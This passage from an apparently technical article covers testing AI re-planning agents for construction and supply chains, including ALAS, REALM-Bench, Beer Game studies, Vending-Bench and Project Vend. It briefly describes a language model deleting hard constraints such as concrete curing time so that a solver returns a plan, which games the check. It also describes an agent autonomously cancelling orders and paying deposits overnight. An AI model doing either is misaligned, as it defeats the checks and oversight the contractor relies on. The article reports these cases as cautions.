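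The test is small, with ten runs on one puzzle. Chang and Gerng also left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the delay test, although it had consistently produced feasible plans for the original dinner. Current models are much stronger than any of these and would probably fail less often. But a contractor still couldn't tell by reading a well-written schedule whether it was one of the failures.

### Model, solver and checker

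A common arrangement gives the language model only the part of the job that needs language. For the cold store it works like this:

1. The language model reads the port's notice and turns it into a constraint, such as "the steel arrives no earlier than 24 June".
2. The solver computes the cheapest plan that satisfies this constraint and all the existing ones.
3. A separate program checks the plan. It confirms that the frame starts only when the steel and the crane are both on site, that the crane is never in two places at once, and that the costs add up.
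4. The language model explains the result to the project manager.

If the check fails, the program sends the errors back for another attempt. After a fixed number of attempts it should stop and call a person.

OptiGuide, the Microsoft system described earlier, divides the work between model and solver in the same way. The checker is separate because a language model that has made a mistake may well repeat it when asked to review its own plan. *ALAS* (Geng and Chang, 2025) calls this circular verification and lists it among the main reasons why language models plan badly. Most of the checks in step 3 don't need a language model, since ordinary code can compare two dates and will do it the same way every time.

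### Errors in the translation

The checker compares the plan with the constraints. If the language model writes a wrong constraint in step 1, a plan that satisfies it will pass, so the translation is the weakest point of the arrangement.

| What the text says | What the model writes | What the solver then does |
|---|---|---|
| The port may close (a 40% chance) | The port is closed | Moves the crane for €67,000, when keeping the booking costs €46,800 on average |
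| The client wants the building on time | No late days allowed, even in a storm | Switches to supplier B for €360,000 |
| The closure will delay the steel by ten days | A ten-day closure, plus steel that is ten days late | Plans for a delay of twenty days |
| The port is closed until Friday | The port is closed, with no end date | Avoids the port for the rest of the project |
| The steel will be late | A new date for the steel, but no link to the crane | Leaves the crane on site with nothing to lift |

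The solver works correctly in each of these cases. The mistake in the second case is especially easy to miss because the client did ask for "on time". But the contract sets a penalty of €15,000 a day for lateness, so the model should have entered that as a cost instead of forbidding late days.

When the solver reports that no plan satisfies all the constraints, a language model instructed to produce a plan may delete constraints until the solver returns one. If the model deletes the minimum curing time for concrete, the resulting plan is dangerous. The software should list which constraints the model may relax and refuse any change to the others.

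Several precautions help with translation. The model can fill in a short record, like the one for new rules but with the event's probability added, instead of writing code freely. The software can then show a person the record beside the original text, and the two take much less time to read than a schedule. It can also give every temporary constraint an expiry date, so last month's storm doesn't affect next month's plan.

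Test cases with known answers are also useful. If the steel is ten days late, the crane booking is unchanged and other work is done first, the cold store model should return €117,000. A result of €57,000 means the model leaves out the cost of the idle crane, and €177,000 means it leaves out the float. The test takes a second to run, and the software can repeat it after every change to the model.

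### ALAS

ALAS is a research system from Stanford University that combines a language model, a separate checker and a repair procedure. Chang and Geng described it in May 2025, and Geng and Chang published a revised version in November.

In the revised version, ALAS first sets out the roles, the order of the work and the constraints. It labels each dependency with what a repair may change about it: the timing, the order, the resource, or nothing. A frozen crane booking would be labelled "nothing". ALAS then creates an agent for each role and converts the workflow into a format that standard workflow software can run. As the plan runs, ALAS records every change in a log that keeps the earlier versions.

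When something goes wrong, ALAS edits the smallest part of the plan it can. A validator then checks the result using short extracts from the log and none of the planner's reasoning. If the plan still breaks a constraint, ALAS widens the repair, and if the repair requires too much work, it recomputes the whole plan. Finally, it picks the best valid plan. ALAS also attaches compensating actions (later actions that offset ones already carried out) to individual steps, an approach that Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* borrows from databases.

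Chang and Gerng explain the repair with the example of a small factory. Five jobs each pass through three machines in a set order, and each machine can do only one thing at a time. Schedulers call this a job shop, and the time until the last job finishes is the makespan. The original schedule has a makespan of 19 time units, but one machine breaks down from time 5 to time 8.

ALAS first delays the interrupted work until the machine is running again. That machine's agent notifies the agents for the machines that do the next steps, and those agents delay their own work and pass the message on. The resulting schedule is valid but takes 26 units, because three units of downtime have caused four more of waiting.

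The agents then try to reorder the queues. They look for the final steps of jobs, because delaying a final step holds up nothing else in that job. Moving two of these to the end of a queue opens a gap that lets two other steps start seven units earlier. In a real factory, starting a step earlier means someone has to fetch half-finished parts and prepare the machine sooner. ALAS therefore applies a penalty, here one unit, and accepts a move only if the time saved is greater than the penalty. The final schedule takes 22 units, which is the original 19 plus the three of downtime.

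The wider repair for the cold store works the same way, with yard paving filling the gap left by the late steel. The penalties would need to change, though, because ALAS has no penalty for delaying work. That may be reasonable for parts waiting in a factory, but a contractor pays €10,000 to delay a crane.

#### The May results

Both versions use standard job-shop problems, for which researchers have published the best schedules found so far. On seven problems from the Taillard set, the May version's schedules were on average 0.86% longer than the best known ones. Schedules from machine-learning methods were 15% to 25% longer, and those from simple rules were up to 34% longer. On a harder set, usually called DMU, the May version's schedules were about 19% longer than the best known ones.

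Chang and Gerng then simulated 20 random machine failures on the DMU problems. ALAS had an average gap of 19.8%, the lowest of the methods they compared. On a year-long programme, a gap that size would be about ten weeks.

Chang and Gerng acknowledge that classical solvers consistently beat language models on problems without disruptions. A contractor most needs a comparison with a solver that recomputes the whole schedule after each failure, but the rival methods they list are all simple rules or learned methods. The test therefore can't show whether local repair beats full re-planning.

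The figures for language models working alone are weaker evidence still. Chang and Gerng asked each model to choose an optimisation method and predict the makespan it would achieve, so the figures may not correspond to any real schedule. They also acknowledge that nobody has tried ALAS in a real factory, that it depends on a language model writing reliable code for the agents, and that it treats task times and penalties as constant.

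#### The November results

The headline result in November is a success rate of 83.7%, where success means only that the run returned a result. Geng and Chang tested ALAS with four language models on 45 problems from five sets, and the results for each model are much less impressive.

| Language model | Success alone | Success within ALAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 48.9% |
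| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Only Claude improved. Geng and Chang got 83.7% by taking the best model within ALAS for each of five problem sets and averaging the sets equally, although one set has 16 problems and another has three. Weighting every problem equally gives 77.8%. Choosing the best model for each set without ALAS, and averaging in the same way, gives 81.6%, so ALAS adds about two percentage points on this measure. A real user also wouldn't know in advance which model to choose.

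A more useful experiment removed parts of the system. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 98.1% on what Geng and Chang call the optimal rate. The score fell to 45.4% without repair and to 25.4% without the validator. Removing the validator lowered the score more than removing repair did for all four models, which supports having a separate checker. I'd be careful with the exact numbers, though.

ALAS with GPT-4o returned a result for only two thirds of the problems, so the optimal rate can't be the share of all problems solved optimally. The scores for the full system with Claude also differ between tables, with 77.2% in one and 85.5% in another.

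Geng and Chang include the log of a repair that failed. The problem had 20 jobs with 15 steps each, so a complete schedule needed 300 entries, but the one that ALAS loaded had 244. GPT-4o had reported a makespan of 1,250 for a schedule that ran to 665. The validator found 88 violations, and five rounds of repair reduced them to 76, 28, 10, 6 and then 2. One of the last two was a step that started too early. The other was that three whole jobs were missing, which moving tasks around could not fix because those jobs weren't in the schedule. ALAS rejected the plan, tried to compute everything again and stopped with a warning that a person might have to intervene. Stopping was right, but a checker should report how serious the remaining errors are as well as how many there are.

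### REALM-Bench

Most tests of planning give a model one problem and score one answer. *REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) contains eleven problems, several of which change while the plan is running. Geng and Chang later expanded it to 14.

In the ride-sharing task, three vehicles take five passengers to an airport, then traffic builds up on the airport route and a local road closes. In the wedding task, roads close while two cars are collecting guests, a gift and some clothes before a photo session at three. The planner has to know where each car is when a road closes, because a car that has already passed the closed road needs no new route. A language model doesn't track the cars' positions unless the software around it records them and supplies them to the model.

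In the family dinner example, James's flight leaves three hours late, so the family could know about the delay three hours before the original landing time. According to Geng and Chang, existing systems based on language models didn't adjust the plan until that landing time, which wasted the warning. If the ship carrying the steel left port a week late, the contractor would make the same mistake by waiting until the steel missed its delivery date to change the plan.

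Two larger tasks are closer to commercial work. One is disaster relief, with trucks, helicopters, blocked roads and sudden requests from hospitals. The other is building a data centre, where an earthquake or a typhoon can delay shipments by a month and raise the price of that quarter's shipment by 30%. Each month of delay costs $60 million, and the planner can pay to speed up deliveries, cooling or testing.

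The data centre task also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The description specifies one million processors, but the table that summarises it lists 100,000. At 50,000 processors per cluster, the first figure requires twenty clusters and the second requires two. Faster testing doubles the cost in the description but triples it in the table, from $15 million to $45 million. A solver would produce an optimal plan for either version. An agent that receives a contract like this should report the conflicts and ask which figures are right.

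REALM-Bench is more useful for its problems than for its results. Geng and Chang's worked comparison uses a ride-sharing problem with no disruption, so it doesn't test re-planning. The best plan covers 87 kilometres, while the plans from GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both used an unnecessary third vehicle and covered 123. Geng and Chang call this a 41% improvement, but the best plan is 29% shorter. ALAS averaged 95.1 kilometres over ten runs on what appears to be the same problem, so it didn't always find the best plan either.

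All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model can do. Anyone choosing an agent now could run the disruption tasks on it, after correcting the inconsistent figures.

### Plans that change too often

An agent can do damage by revising too often, even if it makes no mistakes in each revision. Suppose the chance that the port closes rises to 70%, falls to 50% the next day and rises to 75% the day after. All three forecasts arrive before the crane company's notice deadline, and both slots stay free. The break-even point is 57%, so an agent that follows the forecast moves the crane, moves it back and moves it again, paying the €10,000 fee each time.

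Adding the three late days and the cost of doing other work first brings the total to €87,000. Leaving the crane alone would have cost €87,750 on average under the final forecast, so the fees have used up almost all the benefit of acting.

Production planners call plan instability "nervousness". In a factory, it spreads through the parts list because moving one finished product by a week changes the order dates for all its components. Batch sizes can make it worse. If a supplier sells bolts in boxes of 100, a change in demand from 100 bolts to 101 doubles the order. Language models are another source of instability because they can give different plans for the same data.

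Some of the instability in the crane example comes from bad arithmetic. When the forecast fell to 50%, the agent compared the two slots as if it had never moved the booking, but it had already paid the first fee and couldn't recover it. Keeping the later slot would have cost another €57,000, while moving back would have cost a new €10,000 fee plus an average of €58,500 for the storm, so the agent should have kept the later slot. On these figures, it should move the crane to the later slot when the chance of closure rises above 57%, and move it back only if the chance falls below 40%. Between those points it should leave the booking alone. An agent that followed this rule would pay only one fee, and it would be no less responsive, because the rule only adds a real cost that the other agent ignored.

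Waiting until the notice deadline would also have meant a single fee, as long as nobody else took the later slot in the meantime.

#### Penalties for change

Changing a plan can inconvenience people in ways that don't appear on an invoice. Crews have to rearrange their weeks, and a crane company that has had three changes may be less helpful about a fourth. A planner can account for this by having the solver minimise the cost of the plan plus a penalty for each booking it changes. ALAS, for example, includes a penalty for moving work.

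If the contractor adds a €10,000 penalty on top of the crane fee, the agent moves the crane only when the chance of closure is above 66% and moves it back only when the chance is below 32%. This makes the agent slower to respond. At 65%, it keeps the booking, although moving the crane would save €9,050 on average. The expected loss from any one such decision can't exceed the penalty, so the contractor can set the penalty at the most it would pay to avoid disturbing everyone again. The penalty should also vary by task, since moving a crane disturbs more people than moving a delivery of sand.

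#### Frozen periods

A frozen period is blunter because it stops the agent from changing the near-term part of the plan, however much a change would save. Crews and suppliers can then rely on those dates, and the rule is easy to explain and enforce in software.

The crane company requires five days' notice, so freezing the booking for the last five days before the lift costs the contractor nothing. A ten-day freeze can cost money. If the forecast reaches 75% a week before the lift, the agent can't move the crane, and keeping it costs €20,750 more on average than moving it. A person can still approve the change, so the contractor's loss depends on whether anyone is available to do it. A sensible starting point is to freeze each type of task for the longest notice that a supplier or crew needs, with extra days only where late changes have caused trouble.

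Frozen periods also need an exception for plans that have become impossible. For example, the frozen plan may still have the frame going up on Tuesday when the port has closed and the steel can't arrive. A solver that must both keep that date and wait for the steel will report that no plan exists. The software should then show a person which frozen task conflicts with which fact, and the cheapest plan possible if only that task is released.

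## Testing whether the agent decides consistently

A re-planning agent that gives different plans for the same data is a nuisance if a person reads each plan before the agent acts on it, but if the agent commits money without this review, one bad plan can cost more than many good ones save.

Suppose the contractor runs an agent 100 times on the cold store's storm warning, with the chance of closure at 40%. In 95 runs the agent keeps the crane booking and risks a €117,000 loss, which costs €46,800 on average. In the other five it switches to supplier B for €360,000. The average across all 100 runs is €62,460. Another agent that moves the crane every time costs €67,000. The erratic agent costs less on average, but the contractor is building only one cold store, and this agent has a one in twenty chance of paying €360,000 to avoid a loss of at most €117,000.

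Consistency isn't enough either, since the rival agent wastes €20,200 every time. A test has to measure how good the usual decision is and how bad the rare decisions are.

### The Beer Game with AI players

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the human players of the Beer Game, a classroom supply chain simulation from the 1960s, with language models. Each week, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Orders take time to pass on, and shipments then take two weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, which is four cases a week for the first four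 weeks and eight a week after that.

People usually handle this small change badly. The retailer runs short and orders extra, then orders more the next week, forgetting the beer already on the way. The wholesaler sees a bigger jump than the retailer did and overreacts in turn. Supply chain researchers call this growth in order swings the bullwhip effect.

In the AI version, four copies of the same language model each run one company without seeing the others' information. Long and colleagues compared their costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in all. The best arrangement used a small open model with a budget limit and gave all four agents a feed of current customer demand. The agents' costs over a 20-week game were then 80% below the student average. The model is called Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the results table, so it isn't clear which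 one produced this result.

The student average of $3,207 is also easy to beat, because four of the eleven teams spent more than $4,700. The median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini, with no extra help, averaged $2,142, a third less than the student average, but seven of the eleven teams did better. The best arrangement's result is more convincing, because its average of $652 beat even the best student team. Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team that had spent $208,920, which makes the students look better than they were.

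To measure consistency, they ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model with nothing changed between runs.

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation | Variation (standard deviation ÷ mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

The worst run with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the model's average, although the customers and instructions were the same. Costs varied at least as much among the seven student teams that played 25 weeks. One team spent $79,879, and Long and colleagues left it out of the average. The other six spent between $1,583 and $14,755, with an average of about $6,239 (the paper prints $6,739, which doesn't match the costs it lists). But the students' results varied between different people, and a company can learn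 which of its planners to trust with a large order. It can't tell in advance which run of a model will be a bad one.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues noticed that the differences between runs grew along the chain and over time, and named this agent bullwhip. They measure it with a ratio of variances. For a given week, it is

variance of one company's orders across runs ÷ variance of its customer's orders across the same runs.

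A ratio above 1 means that decisions become less consistent further up the chain. A similar ratio compares one company's variance in successive weeks. Here is an invented case with four identical runs:

| | Retailer, week 15 | Wholesaler, week 15 | Wholesaler, week 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 7 cases | 4 cases | 2 cases |
| Run 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Run 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Run 4 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 8 | 18 |

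In week 15 the wholesaler-to-retailer ratio is 8 ÷ 0.5, or 16. From one week to the next, the wholesaler's own variance grows by a factor of 2.25. The average order is eight cases in every column, so a report of averages would show nothing wrong.

The ordinary bullwhip effect appears in how orders change from week to week within one run. Agent bullwhip is the difference between runs in the orders placed for the same week. A fixed formula that overreacted to demand would produce the ordinary effect but no agent bullwhip, because it would place the same orders in every run.

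With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely, especially late in the game. The pattern persisted when Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases every week, so the agents' own decisions must have caused it. If an agent orders a little more in one run, it has different stock the next week and so faces a different decision. Its supplier also reacts to the larger order.

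Long and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how quickly this can build up. Each company aims to have θ weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order, and its forecast gives a weight of λ to the latest order it received. Each agent's stock target also contains random noise with variance σ². Each step up the chain then multiplies the variance arriving from below by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ),

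and the variance at the fourth company is at least 2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³). With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's orders then have a variance of at least 2σ² and the factory's at least 56σ². Halving every agent's noise would still leave 28σ² at the factory. The model allows negative orders, and Long and colleagues don't claim that language models follow its ordering rule, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

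### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for an inconsistent language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order. The orders still varied widely between runs, and taking the median instead of the most frequent answer made little difference.

Their explanation is that the models lack a stable policy for managing stock. They overreact to unfilled orders and overlook beer already on its way, and asking them again produces the same poor reasoning. This explains the high costs better than the variation, because a model that always made the same mistake would always place the same order. Close votes may explain the rest of the variation. If 51 samples choose eight cases and 49 choose twenty, the order will change when two samples switch from eight to twenty, and the supply chain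 then amplifies the difference.

Voting can also make a re-planning agent more consistent without correcting its errors. If the model misreads shorter hours at the port as a full closure, it may do so in 90 samples out of 100, and the vote would then select the wrong reading.

### What a budget and further training did

A hard budget worked better. Each agent had a fixed sum to spend, and the software rejected any order that exceeded what was left. This stopped the panic orders that follow a shortage. In the 20-week game, costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the best model, which had less room to improve. Llama's variation fell from 46% to 37%, so it was still erratic.

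In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues could cap spending at twice the total customer demand because they had set the demand themselves. A company has to set its limit without knowing future demand, and if the limit is too low, it blocks orders the company needs.

They also trained Qwen-3 4B further with Group Relative Policy Optimisation. In this method, the model plays a group of simulated games and the software compares their costs. It then adjusts the model to make decisions from lower-cost games more likely and decisions from higher-cost games less likely. All four companies shared one model during training, so it learned from the experience of each. The training games used random demand, while the final test used the standard jump in demand from four cases to eight.

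| Qwen-3 4B over 25 weeks | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| With the budget | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| With further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

(The approximate figures come from the percentage reductions that Long and colleagues report.)

The budget made the agents as consistent as training did, without requiring access to the model's internals. Training also made them cheaper to run. Adding the budget to the trained model gave only a small further gain.

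When each company's model was trained separately, on that company's costs alone, orders still varied widely and total costs were well above those of the untrained model. Long and colleagues conclude that training needs cost data from the whole chain. But their successful version also got its best results by scoring each agent on its own costs. The main difference was that the four companies in that version shared a model and pooled their experience, so the sharing may matter more than the measure of cost. Real companies would have to give data to their suppliers and customers either to pool experience or to train on the whole chain's costs.

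The trained model was also tested in the same game it had trained on, with the same delays and prices. It is unknown how well it would perform if a shipment took ten days longer than usual.

### Wording, information and larger models

Small changes to an agent's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Long and colleagues changed the goal from minimising total costs to minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, the only costs in the game. In their table, average costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the best model, and fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures contradict their claim that the effect on advanced models is negligible.

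Tone can have a similar effect. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave Beer Game agents different attitudes to risk. The cautious agents, which ordered extra to avoid running out, amplified order swings the most, and the risk-neutral agents the least. Adding "avoid delays at all costs" to an agent's instructions could therefore make its orders less stable, so a contractor should repeat the tests after any such edit.

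Studies disagree about whether extra information helps agents. In Long and colleagues' tests, sharing current customer demand helped every model, but the advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis than when they received current demand alone. Sharing stock levels helped little and often increased the swings in orders. By contrast, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that sharing stock levels reduced the swings for every group of agents they tested.

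Jiang and colleagues' tests included GPT-5, a larger model than the GPT-5 mini in Long and colleagues' games, and order swings still grew along the chain. GPT-5's median order variance was about 14, lower than the 20 and 31 in two studies of human players. But customer demand in these games was random, so the results don't separate the agents' inconsistency from changes in demand.

Unlike Long and colleagues' work, the same study includes a comparison with a simple formula that sets each order from recent demand, stock and incoming deliveries. Orders set by the formula showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. A formula also gives the same answer every time it gets the same inputs, which is another reason to leave quantities and dates to a solver.

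### Autonomy and cost

An agent that consults people more often might be expected to make fewer expensive mistakes. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, looked for a link between autonomy and cost in another version of the Beer Game. Their autonomy score is

w₁ × (share of tasks the agent created itself) + w₂ × (1 − share of tasks on which it consulted someone),

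where the two weights add up to 1. If an agent creates seven of its ten tasks and consults on two, equal weights give it a score of 0.75.

They ran 240 ten-week games. In each game, they gave one company's agent one of five instructions, ranging from leaving every decision to the user to working fully independently, and gave the other three agents the middle instruction.

| Company | Average cost | Change in cost as the score rises from 0 to 1 | p-value |
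|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.17 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.03 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.57 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none existed. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the link is significant only for the distributor and the retailer, and it runs in opposite directions for the two. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that agents far from the customer benefit from autonomy, while those close to the customer need more oversight.

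These results are weak support for that conclusion. The simulated user approved every request, so consulting could never correct a mistake, and the study can't show whether human review helps. Most autonomy scores were also high, with an average of 0.83, which leaves few cases of low autonomy to compare. Causation may also run the other way, since an agent with a growing backlog might ask for help more often, which would lower its score.

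The score is more useful for monitoring. If an agent used to consult someone on one change in five and now does so on one in fifty, perhaps after a model update, the contractor would want to know.

### Businesses run by agents

In the Beer Game, the agent chooses one number a week. In Vending-Bench 2, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, it runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries arrive late or fail, and customers demand refunds. A run takes about 2,000 turns. In results that AI Engineer (2026) published from a conference talk, Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The chart's scale stops at $10,000, while Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

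The headline score is an average of five runs, which are too few to reliably detect rare failures. If an agent fails badly in one run in twenty, there is a 77% chance that none of the five runs will include a bad failure.

The agents' failures are more informative. In the original Vending-Bench, according to The Decoder, breakdowns typically began when an agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't. The agent then got stuck in a loop or gave up. At the cold store, an agent that wrongly believed the steel had arrived would call in the crane at €6,000 a day with nothing to lift.

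In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put Claude in charge of a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase the agent lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, which had newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the agent's job easier.

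Adding a second agent as a manager helped less. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots, much as the repeated samples did in the Beer Game.

Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A simulated year of vending would not have revealed that weakness. The shop's better results also don't show that the agent could make purchases unsupervised, because it had no way to pay and had to ask a person before each one.

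Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines in company offices, with agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year. Real businesses produce surprises that no simulation contains, but each surprise happens only once, so nobody can tell whether the agent would handle it the same way again. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning these businesses' operating histories into tests that agents can repeat.

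### Replaying past disruptions

A contractor can do the same with its own records. It needs to, because the Beer Game has only one product, one supplier per company and fixed delivery times. The game leaves out port closures from storms, cancellation fees and contracts that require five days' notice.

For each past disruption, the contractor collects the plan, forecasts, emails and prices as they stood on the day. The software then feeds them to the agent in order, with the clock set to that day, and records what the agent would have done. The test must exclude any information that arrived later. A language model's training data may also include accounts of a famous storm, so recent events make better tests, as do older ones with changed names and dates.

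The set has to include false alarms. Suppose the contractor's files hold ten storm warnings like the cold store's, and the port closed after four of them. Over the ten cases, keeping the crane booking would have cost €468,000 and moving it every time would have cost €670,000. But people tend to keep good records only of the storms that hit. On those four cases alone, keeping the booking still costs €468,000 but moving it costs only €268,000, so the test would favour an agent that overreacts to every warning.

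For the same reason, the contractor should score each decision on what the agent could have known at the time. Keeping the booking at a 40% chance of closure is right even if the port then closes.

Replay is less informative once the agent departs from what people did. If the agent cancels an order that the planners kept, the contractor can't tell from the records how the supplier would have responded. The contractor can estimate the costs after that point with a simulation, or score only the agent's first decision.

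### Repeating runs and reporting the worst

Each case needs many identical runs. If an agent completes 30 without a serious error, its true error rate could still be about 10%. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of clean runs. Ruling out an error rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs. That is too many for every case, but practical for a few in which a mistake would be very damaging.

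The contractor can then change details that shouldn't affect the decision, for example by reordering the emails or replacing "a 40% chance that the port closes" with "a 60% chance that it stays open". It should also change details that should affect the decision, such as the chance of closure. The agent should keep the crane booking in every run at 40% and move it in every run at 80%.

Disagreement between runs matters only to the extent that some of the choices are worse than others. At a 55% chance of closure, just below the break-even point, keeping the booking costs €64,350 on average and moving it costs €67,000. An agent that splits evenly between the two therefore spends only €1,325 more on average than one that always keeps the booking. An agent that switches to supplier B once in 100 runs is more consistent but far more dangerous.

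A useful report therefore gives the mean cost, the highest cost, the share of runs that cost more than the contractor could comfortably lose, and the full record of the worst few runs. For the erratic agent at the start of this section, the mean would be €62,460 and the maximum €360,000, with 5% of runs above €100,000. The records might then show that the agent misread "on time" as a ban on late days in all five bad runs, a mistake the contractor can fix.

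Some tests should also cover months of a project, with each decision feeding into the next. Agent bullwhip builds up over time, so an agent that passes every test of a single decision can still drift. If a supplier also uses an agent, the test should include a simulated version of the supplier's agent that reacts to the contractor's orders.

### A trial without authority

After replay, the agent can run in shadow mode alongside the human planners on a live project. It receives the same data they do and writes the orders and messages it would send, but the software doesn't send them.

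The planners should make their decisions before they see the agent's, or the comparison will partly measure its influence on them. The project follows the planners' choices, so each morning the software resets the agent's plan to the real one. Someone then reviews the disagreements, starting with the most expensive, and decides who was right on the information available, since it will sometimes be the agent.

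Shadow mode is good at exposing everyday problems, such as missing data, duplicate emails and suppliers using different date formats, but poor at testing rare disruptions such as storms. If a serious disruption happens about every two months, a three-month trial will probably include only one or two, so the evidence on them still has to come mainly from replay. The trial also can't show how suppliers would react to the agent's messages, because they never receive any.

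The contractor should decide what counts as a pass before the trial begins, when nobody has a result to defend. A pass applies only to the version tested. In the Beer Game, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, but another update could raise them. After any change to the model, the instructions or the data, the contractor should run the replay cases again before the agent places another order.

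## How a wrong change becomes a payment or a contract

Changing a supplier's name in a plan costs nothing until the change reaches the purchasing and accounting software that many companies connect to their planning systems. If that software acts on the plan automatically, a wrong date or quantity can become an order and then a payment without anyone entering it again.

### The path from plan to payment

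A wrong change usually leads first to a requisition, an internal request to buy something. Planning software can create one automatically when the plan needs more of an item than the company has, or needs it sooner. Changing a date can lead to a purchase as easily as changing a quantity. For example, if the agent schedules the cold store's frame a week earlier, the software may request express delivery of the bolts.

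The purchasing software turns the requisition into a purchase order, which sets out the goods, the price and the delivery date, and sends it to the supplier. The supplier accepts by returning a confirmation, or sometimes just by starting work. After delivery, someone on site records what arrived, and the supplier sends an invoice. The accounting software then compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check that accountants call a three-way match. If all three match, the invoice joins the next batch of payments and the bank sends the money.

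| Step | Last point at which stopping is cheap |
|---|---|
| Change to the plan | Before the software creates a requisition |
| Requisition | Before it becomes a purchase order |
| Purchase order | Before the supplier accepts it |
| Supplier's acceptance | Before the supplier buys material or turns away other work |
| Delivery | Before the lorry leaves |
| Invoice match | Before the software approves the invoice |
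| Payment | Before the bank sends the money |
| Cancellation of an existing order | Before the notice leaves the company |

The contractor can stop the order on its own until it goes out, but after that it needs the supplier's cooperation. Blocking an invoice stops the payment, but the contractor may still owe the money if the order is binding. The time available to catch a mistake also depends on the payment method. A transfer that waits for the next day's batch leaves hours, while an instant transfer in euros normally arrives within ten seconds.

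The later checks compare the delivery and the invoice with the order, so they are good at catching suppliers who overcharge or deliver too little but poor at catching a mistake in the order itself. If the agent orders 20,000 bolts when the frame needs 2,000, and the supplier delivers and bills for 20,000, then the order, delivery record and invoice all match.

Deposits get an even weaker check, because nothing has arrived when a deposit falls due and the software can compare only the invoice with the order. A cancellation may get no check, since it takes one email and the fee becomes payable before any invoice exists. Controls on outgoing payments would therefore come too late to stop the contractor becoming liable for supplier A's €180,000.

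Coupa's agent, described earlier, leaves the final release of the money to a person or a separate system. JP Morgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card are testing payments without a person at that step. CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*, which relays a CNBC report, describes a first trial in which Hyundai Card's agent requested a currency exchange to keep enough euros in its account. The exchange was simulated. The eventual aim is for AI systems to initiate, approve and verify transfers themselves, with software rejecting any request above a set limit. The bank gives $5 million as an example limit, which would have allowed every transaction in the next example.

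### One night at the cold store

Suppose the contractor's agent acts first and people audit it later. The project manager has told it to "avoid delay above all". Supplier B sent a quote last week, and its sales software automatically accepts any order at the quoted price. The evening forecast gives a 90% chance of gales off the coast and a 40% chance that the port closes. The agent misreads this as a 90% chance that the port closes.

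| Time | What happens | Committed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The agent records a 90% chance of closure | €0 |
| 22:02 | It changes the steel supplier in the plan from A to B | €0 |
| 22:03 | It sends supplier A a cancellation notice | €180,000 |
| 22:04 | It sends supplier B an order for €1,080,000 | €180,000 |
| 22:05 | B's software accepts the order and returns an invoice for the 10% deposit | €288,000 |
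| 22:07 | The accounting software matches the invoice to the order, and the bank sends €108,000 | €288,000 |
| 07:30 | The project manager reads the log | €288,000 |

Someone could have stopped the change without any loss until just before 22:03, a minute after the plan changed. Blocking the payment at 22:07 would have kept €108,000 in the bank but would have been too late to save supplier A's order.

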